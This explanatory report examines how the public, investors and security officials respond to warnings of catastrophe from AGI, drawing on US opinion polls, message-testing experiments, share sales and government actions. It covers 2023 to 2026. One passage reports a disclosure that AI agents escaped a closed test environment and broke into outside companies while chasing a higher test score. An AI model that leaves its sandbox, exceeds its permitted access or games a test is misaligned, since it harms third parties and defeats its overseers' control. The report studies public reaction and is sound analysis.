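# How the public, investors and security officials hear warnings of AGI catastrophe

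## The warnings, the audiences and how a reaction is measured

Since 2023, AI researchers and the heads of companies that build AI have warned in public that the technology could kill vast numbers of people or permanently take control from humans. Most of them are referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all such work. Voters, investors, security officials and legislators have all heard these warnings but have responded differently.

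In June 2026, 82% of likely US voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). On 18 November 2026, investors bought 980 million shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The total had risen to $93.5 billion when the sale closed two days later, because the underwriters had used their option to buy more shares (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks before it sells shares, had told those buyers that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlighted that phrase on the day the prospectus became public.

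A common explanation is that the public hears danger where elites hear opportunity and rivalry. The two events fit that explanation but don't prove it, because voters and investors answered different questions five months apart, and the same person can be both a voter and an investor.

### What the words mean

In this report, a catastrophe warning is a public statement that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Others use "catastrophic" more loosely. Semafor reports an MIT survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a better than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome before 2030. The survey's threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale harm, so a computer failure could qualify through financial losses alone. Warnings about lost jobs or a ruinous cyberattack fall outside this report's definition,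 though the same speaker often issues both kinds.

Someone who hears danger in a catastrophe warning concludes that AI should be restrained, someone who hears opportunity concludes that AI is worth owning, and someone who hears rivalry concludes that an adversary must not get it first. One listener can have several of these reactions. For example, a senator can call for a licensing scheme for AI companies and a lead over China in the same speech.

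This report uses "elites" to mean people with direct influence over AI funding or policy: investors, company founders, security officials and legislators. These people are in very different positions. Legislators, unlike fund managers, answer to voters, and founders issue many of the warnings that the other three groups hear.

### Why one warning supports three conclusions

An AI system that could end human control would have to out-plan, out-hack or out-persuade the people trying to stop it. If it obeyed its owner, a system with those abilities would be worth a great deal of money and would give a state an advantage in intelligence and war. So a listener who believes the warning already accepts that the technology is very powerful, which is the premise on which a buyer or a defence ministry acts. Whether the listener then favours restraint, investment or building the system first depends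 on a further belief about control. If nobody can control the system, restraint follows. An investor who thinks the owner can control it, at least for long enough to make a profit, has a reason to buy, and an official who expects a rival state to build it regardless has a reason to build it first.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written passages that work in all three ways. In a January 2026 essay he asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate. In an extract reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called this a dangerous situation and thought a competent official would describe it to a head of state as perhaps the most serious national security threat ever. He meant the image as a warning, but an investor could reasonably ask what 50 million such workers would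 earn, and a general could ask who would command them. Later that year, writing about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model skilled at finding weaknesses in software, Amodei discussed the risks and then remarked that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

A company's warning about its own technology can also advertise it, even when the warning is sincere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called Amodei's January essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy. He reasons that Anthropic's work to prevent catastrophe also makes its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers will pay for. He does not accuse Amodei of insincerity. Anthropic's founders came close to making the same point in their letter to prospective shareholders, where they wrote that "anything so powerful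 can be used for ill as well as good", as reported by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an attention hazard as the risk created by merely drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even ones that are already "known". Someone who wants to do harm faces countless possible methods and does not know which would work best. If defenders concentrate their public discussion on viral attacks, they suggest to that person that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

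For AGI, the attention hazard is that a warning about the technology draws people towards building it. Bostrom's example involves an adversary who wants to cause harm, whereas an investor or government that pursues AGI usually expects to do good or at least to stay safe. His typology also covers only true information, so the money and rivalry that warnings attract are an attention hazard in his sense only if AGI is as powerful as the warnings imply. Otherwise the money is being spent on hype, which is a different kind of mistake.

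Bostrom also did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy infers that the idea is valuable. He accepted that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, but was inclined to hope that it reduces the risk on balance. His paper lists ways harm can happen but does not estimate how often it does.

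### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They proposed no measures and gave no probability. Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

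Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words, on 26 January 2026. He warned of AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that escapes human control, widespread job losses and the concentration of wealth and power. He also wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Kahn noted that Amodei had raised each of these dangers before, though sometimes in milder language or with longer timelines. The newer material was in his proposed remedies, which included a progressive tax that might apply specifically to AI companies' profits.

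The next warnings followed an actual loss of control. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models at about the same time.

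On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Amodei and senior executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 names and printed the text, which began with the "dramatically better future" that AI might help create. The signers left open whether anyone should use the tools, though some news reports described the letter as a call for a pause.

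On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A race here means companies or states competing to build AGI first and taking less care as a result. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* sets out his argument more fully. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. In his view, they see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on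 making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was right and personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade.

Paraphrasing quickly changed Coxon's claim. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he said that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. A week later, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reported that Coxon had warned AI could kill all of humanity by then. Many people who reacted to "the Coxon warning" were probably reacting to something like the second version.

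Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei published another essay, calling for deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Altman and Elon Musk, had agreed with him. Altman added that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. The delay was a concrete step, but the rest were calls for a slowdown with no binding terms. Martin, a former US Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down alone without some assurance that the other would not take advantage.

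These warnings differed far more in reach than in content. Lichtenberg points out that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million. A large reaction may therefore reflect how many people saw a warning, or what else was troubling them that month, more than its wording.

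### Four kinds of evidence

Most of what anyone knows about these reactions comes from polls, message tests, prices and capital flows, and official texts and decisions.

Polls record what people say when asked. Pollsters can draw a sample that resembles the population and give each person equal weight, which no market does. But when a poll only asks people to agree or disagree with a statement, like the one behind the 82%, they give up nothing by agreeing. Pollsters separate agreement from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and predicting votes from polls requires both. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction and 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

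A message test is a study that shows people different messages and compares their reactions. If the researchers assign the messages at random, they can attribute differences between the groups to the message rather than to the kind of person who sought it out. In a dial test, a variant used with focus groups, people turn a dial as they listen, so the researchers can see which sentences moved them. Bostrom noted in his typology that a vivid description can set off psychological processes that dry prose does not, which is a reason to care about wording. But a message test guarantees the audience's attention, while outside the study most people never hear the message or soon hear a rival one.

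Prices and capital flows record what people do with money. For a single piece of news, economists use an event study, which estimates the effect on a share price by subtracting the market's movement over the same period:

effect of the news = change in the share price − change in the market

If an AI company's shares fall 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, the method attributes 4 percentage points of the fall to the news. The result reflects only what investors did not already know, so a chief executive who repeats a familiar warning may not move the share price. The method is also less reliable when AI companies make up a large part of the market, because subtracting the market's change then removes some of the news's effect.

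A more basic problem with inferring beliefs about extinction from a purchase is that extinction would make any investment worthless to its owner. Suppose an investor puts the probability of extinction at *p*, and is choosing between an AI share that would pay *V* if humanity survives and a government bond that would pay *B*. The investor compares (1 − *p*)*V* with (1 − *p*)*B*, and the factor (1 − *p*) cancels, so the choice is the same whether *p* is 1% or 50%. An investor could therefore buy Anthropic shares while thinking Hubinger's estimate absurd or too low. A smaller disaster, such as an accident that brought lawsuits or a shutdown order, would hurt the company without affecting the bond, so investors who feared one should pay less for the shares.

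Official texts and decisions include reports, hearings, laws, orders and budgets. Texts show which arguments officials have taken up, but they are easy to produce. In July, for example, President Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI without committing the government to any. Decisions have consequences, but their causes are harder to establish. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. According to Nolan, this followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including fully autonomous weapons. Someone who saw only a list of government actions could mistake it for a response to warnings about dangerous AI.

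Poll answers, share purchases and official orders are therefore not comparable on a single scale. The 82% were judging a rule that would bind every company. One person's decision to buy a share or not does not change the rules and has almost no effect on how fast anyone builds AI, so someone can consistently favour the rule and buy shares while there is no such rule. Hubinger's position is similar, since he thinks the danger is real and still works at one of the companies in the race.

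The measures also differ in whose views they count. A poll counts a pensioner and a fund manager equally. A share sale weights investors by how much they spend and doesn't record people who read the prospectus and decided not to buy. A government order may reflect the judgment of a single office, based on intelligence that neither voters nor investors have seen.

Comparisons are more reliable within one kind of evidence, such as answers to the same poll question before and after a warning, or the prices of AI shares and other shares on the same day. Asking voters, fund managers and officials the same question, with the same trade-offs, would give the most useful evidence for comparing audiences.

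## What opinion polls show about the public

Most Americans want the government to impose binding safety rules on AI companies. Pollsters with different methods and sponsors found this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and opponents rarely reached 25%. The share who want companies to stop building more powerful AI varies much more between polls, from about a fifth to about two-thirds, largely depending on which other answers the pollster offers. These are all American polls, so they don't show how people in Britain, the European Union or China would answer.

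### The AI Policy Institute's survey

The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that promotes oversight of advanced AI, ran the most detailed survey of trade-offs between policies. It questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, before that summer's disclosures about escaped AI agents. The respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, and the institute weighted their answers to match the population on sex, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

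Most of the questions gave voters a choice between two policies. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build in safeguards against extreme risks, including AI that helps make bioweapons and AI that evades human control. Under no regulation, users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. Voters preferred standards by 78% to 8%, and the rest were unsure. A third policy was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

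Support for the same ban fell by 42 points when voters could choose standards instead. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated option than as a call for prohibition. Support for banning local data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, also fell, from 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules to 38% when the data centre came with safeguards. Those safeguards included worker retraining, so some people may have been motivated by concern about jobs rather than AI safety.

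The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support reached 78% partly because the alternative was no rules at all, which few people want. When the alternative was voluntary review or company-led standards, between 22% and 24% chose it, and support for the stricter option was 65% and 62%. It seems to matter less whether people chose between two policies or judged one on its own. Formal review of AI models before release had 68% support against a light-touch approach, and 65% when voters were asked only whether they supported or opposed it.

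Alarming language didn't reliably raise support either. Federal testing for national security risks was the least popular of the eight versions, at 59%. Its wording named cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks (AI Policy Institute, 2026).

### Regulating, slowing and stopping

A year earlier, support for a pause looked much stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its pollster interviewed 2,000 adults by text message and through a web panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

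Respondents rated each approach separately, and many supported several. According to Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), regulation "like software" was more popular than the pause, so it had at least 64% support. Regulation like that of medicines, with extensive testing before release, had about 73%. At least 37% must have supported both, although software companies mostly sell products without prior approval. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was their most popular approach.

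Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked people to choose one of four positions on what US companies should do. Of those polled, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% thought they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

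| Who asked, and when | What people supported | Share | What else they could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63% | No regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | 21% | Mandatory standards |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause until proven safe | 64% | Nothing; rated on its own |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | Slowing down, and two other positions |

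The two lower figures come from the questions that offered moderate restraint as an option. About 20% to 30% of Americans seem to prefer a halt to any milder policy, and roughly another third would accept a halt if the alternative were to leave the companies alone. This helps explain the high figure in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), which reports support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also ban superintelligence. Opponents of such a bill would try to offer voters a milder alternative, and on this evidence the bill could then lose most of its support.

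### What could inflate the figures

The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both want tighter AI rules, so their polls might find more support for them. Pollsters without that interest get slightly lower figures. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by random dialling between 19 and 23 March. It found that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, while 13% thought it was doing enough. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in October 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, though Navigator is itself a progressive polling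 project. The questions differ, but it is hard to attribute more than about ten points to sponsorship.

Sponsors influence which questions people answer and how the results are described. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects dozens of polls and introduces them with the claim that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Most of the polls it lists show only that voters want rules and a slower pace.

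People who volunteer for opt-in survey panels may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting can't correct. Organisers of probability-based panels instead invite people at random. The AI Policy Institute, which uses an opt-in panel, defends its method by noting that in 2023 it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions and the results closely matched. But YouGov (2026) also draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, so the two could share the same bias.

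Opt-in and probability-based panels both show majorities saying AI is moving too fast when asked nearly the same question. On YouGov's opt-in panel, 71% said so in May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% on its probability-based panel in February. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% from an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults on another probability-based panel, run between 24 and 28 September. The opt-in figure is seven or eight points higher, and part of that gap may come from Pew's "not sure" option, which 16% chose. The lowest figure comes from a September poll reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), in which half of voters chose "too fast".

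**Agree/disagree questions.** Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, particularly if they haven't thought about it before. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the three agree/disagree statements drew 82% to 86% agreement, more support than any of the eight oversight questions received. The 82% was for the rule against building smarter-than-human AI before companies can control it. The Future of Life Institute tested almost the same idea by offering people several positions on superhuman AI, and 64% either wanted companies to prove that they could make it safe and control it before building it, or wanted nobody ever to build it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) used a third approach and reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The three surveys sampled different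 people at different times, but the format probably accounts for a good part of the 18 points between 82% and 64%, which makes 64% the safer estimate.

In March 2026, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) included a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it, while 39% chose more harm and 9% chose more good. Offering a middle answer therefore removes the majority expecting more harm, but it also removes most of the optimism.

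The way a poll describes AI can shift opinion further. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and found that 48% expected more good than harm from AI. Monmouth University had found 9% a few months earlier, after describing AI as computers that can "think for themselves". Rethink Priorities also asked about a pause on some AI research, using deliberately neutral wording and including an opposing view. It found 51% in favour, compared with 58% to 61% for YouGov's versions. The Future of Life Institute's respondents read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI before they answered. The descriptions gave both sides, but respondents also read that, according to many researchers, AI might go from expert-level to superhuman within weeks.

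Respondents give up nothing by supporting a hypothetical policy, so pollsters sometimes include a drawback in the question, and support has held up when they do. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. But slower development is a small sacrifice for someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast. A tax, a lost job or a worse product would be a stronger test of support.

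Poll respondents may also invent opinions on the spot, a concern Rethink Priorities raised about its own results. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 53% said they knew only some or hardly anything about AI. But when Bryson Gillette tested its respondents on what AI can currently do, the better-informed were more cautious, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance produced the caution. Among high scorers, 79% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development, at 46%. They may work in the industry or overrate their knowledge.

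### How much of the worry is about extinction

People may want AI regulated because of scams, job losses or their children's homework, so support for regulation doesn't show that they have heard and accepted a warning of catastrophe. Quinnipiac asked about extinction directly in its September poll and found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter were not concerned.

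"Concerned" is ambiguous, as Rethink Priorities had pointed out about an earlier YouGov question. People can choose it because they think extinction is likely, because it would be terrible however unlikely, or because they are anxious about it now. This is consistent with the survey Jain reported, in which 27% of voters considered extinction from AI likely. In 2023 Rethink Priorities separated these meanings and estimated that 22% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

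People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A licensing scheme or a security check would address both concerns, while a ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the less common one. This may be one reason why voters prefer standards to a ban when they can choose between them.

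The warnings of summer 2026 seem to have changed these opinions very little. The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked its harm-or-good question in March and in September, after OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's resignation. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, which is within the margin of error. But the question is about day-to-day life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also repeated its core AI questions on a probability-based panel, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, but the second wave was too early to measure any effect of the September warnings.

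In Navigator polls that asked people to pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, the share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. The rise coincided with the warnings, but also with election campaigns in which data centres were a prominent issue.

### Safety against beating China

Many Americans also see AI as a contest between countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is based on a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June. It found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. More people believed China was ahead (36%) than believed the US was (12%). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI software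 and hardware to adversaries. A slightly larger share of Democrats (77%) than Republicans (74%) supported the general aim of keeping AI from US adversaries.

Poll questions about export controls don't separate concern about rivalry from concern about danger very well. Someone who wants America to win would support the controls, and so would someone who thinks the technology is too dangerous to spread.

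Pollsters get a clearer answer when they ask people to choose between AI safety and keeping the lead over China, and in every such poll people chose safety. In the most direct of these polls, described in Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026 to choose between stricter rules that might cede the AI lead to China and looser rules that would not. A majority chose stricter rules. Republicans were less keen on them than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier the same firm had found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's AI development. So voters want both safety and the lead, and most would give up some of the lead for safety if they had to.

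*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an even more lopsided result from a Fox News poll in December 2025. Eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Public Citizen's collection includes two similar findings. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In 2025 Gallup, in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that 80% of adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Project exists to strengthen the US position in technological competition and had no obvious interest in such a result, which makes it harder to attribute the result to advocates of regulation.

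These questions favor the safety option more than they may appear to. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 version, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that "terrorists and foreign adversaries" could use, so a respondent worried about China had a reason to choose it. Gallup's question, as Public Citizen reports it, mentioned slower development but not a Chinese lead. None of the pollsters described what losing would involve. An official who believes the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate all the others is weighing a much larger loss than "the lead in AI".

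When people rate priorities separately, they also put control of AI ahead of competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. People may disapprove for many reasons, but one respondent, a science teacher in Utah, objected to this argument because she could not see why China's work on AI meant that Americans had to do the same.

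### Who departs from the average

| Question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Men | Women | Youngest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (AI Policy Institute, June) | 56% | 61% | 52% | 47% | 65% | 41% | 73% |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University, March) | 38% | 49% | 28% | 32% | 44% | 35% | 31% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September) | 64% | 76% | 54% | – | – | – | – |
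| More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator Research, October) | 40% | 46% | 34% | 34% | 45% | – | – |
| US lead in AI extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June) | 43% | 34% | 54% | 50% | 36% | 26% | 56% |

*All figures are from 2026. The youngest group is 18–34 for the AI Policy Institute, adults born from 1997 for Quinnipiac and 18–29 for Pew. The oldest is 65 and over, except for Quinnipiac, where it is people born before 1946.*

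The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points between the parties on its main safety questions and calls them negligible. Its survey included about 339 Republicans. If it included about as many Democrats, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly ten points, so the survey can't distinguish a small difference from none. The 11-point gap on export controls is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The parties differed more in Quinnipiac's March poll and the AP-NORC survey, where Democrats were more than 20 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned or to think AI is moving too fast.

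Democrats and Republicans feel differently about AI but want similar rules. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. In between, a Republican who promotes AI replaced a Democrat as president, and people may have been judging the technology partly by who was in charge of it. Still, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

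The most consistent difference is between men and women. Women are more worried than men in every survey that reports results by sex, and less interested in American leadership in AI. Navigator found men evenly divided between anxiety (34%) and hope (35%), while 45% of women were anxious and 21% hopeful. Mothers were also much more anxious than fathers (46% to 29%), so parenthood alone doesn't explain the gap. Women were already more likely than men to support a pause in 2023, so the gap predates the recent warnings.

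Polls conflict on how concern about AI varies with age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rises steeply with age, but Quinnipiac found almost no difference between generations. Ortutay and Sanders reported that people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about the speed of AI. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, above the average of 39% and up 11 points in a year. One reason for the conflict may be that the AI Policy Institute asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and younger people, who use AI more, can be both excited and worried. Its age groups are also small, roughly 200 to 400 people each, and come from an opt-in panel of likely voters. This survey alone is not enough to conclude that young people are relaxed about AI.

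The age pattern is much clearer on international rivalry. People aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to tell Pew that American leadership in AI matters a great deal. Younger adults are also warier of military uses of AI. Quinnipiac found that people born in 1997 or later opposed, by 69% to 24%, letting the military use AI to select targets, while the oldest group narrowly supported it.

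## What experiments show about which warnings persuade the public

Message tests that randomly assign participants can isolate a warning's effect on public opinion. Polls can't, because a voter who wants strict rules on AI may have read Amodei's essay, lost work to a chatbot or distrusted technology companies for years.

Much of the apparent disagreement between researchers arises because they measure different effects. A message polls well if most people agree with it. It persuades if people who hear it end up with different views from similar people who didn't. It mobilises if it makes them more likely to act, for example by signing a petition, contacting a representative or switching their vote. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Only 6% disagreed, so the message polls extremely well but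 would persuade few people. Someone could also be persuaded to double their estimate of the chance of extinction and still do nothing about it.

### Belief in extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on extinction risks, provided early evidence that warnings can persuade. Its *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study in which 500 American and Dutch adults estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to end humanity. Depending on the article or video they saw, between 26% and 64% moved AI up the list afterwards or mentioned it for the first time.

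The Observatory had no control group. People who answer the same question minutes apart, before and after an alarming video, can guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The Observatory also didn't check how long the change lasted, though it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Later researchers added a control group and still found the effect, though it was modest. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be the same across topics.

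Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already happening, such as biased systems and misinformation. In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. In June, they rated all three.

| What participants rated after the extinction headlines | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
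|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
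| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

*The adjusted p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.*

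In both experiments that used a five-point scale, extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. On the ten-point scale, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. The headlines did not consistently change beliefs about AI's immediate harms. The one sizeable fall, in May, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and became a small rise when the researchers repeated the question in June. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good grounds for rejecting the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, at least for people who read a few headlines once.

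Hoes and Gilardi's participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction, and thought AI more capable of causing the immediate harms. They judged the two about equally serious if they did happen. Hoes and Gilardi also came to suspect that their question about capability combined how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the quarter of a point may not be purely a change in expected danger.

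A warning may persuade people less when they also read counterarguments. The research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 people on arguments for AI risk. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, participants who also read counterarguments lowered their estimate of existential risk more often than they raised it. Without the counterarguments, the average estimate rose by 1.3%. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, which makes such a small change hard to interpret.

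A live discussion that included objections had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation in which he raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues. Before and after the event, participants estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

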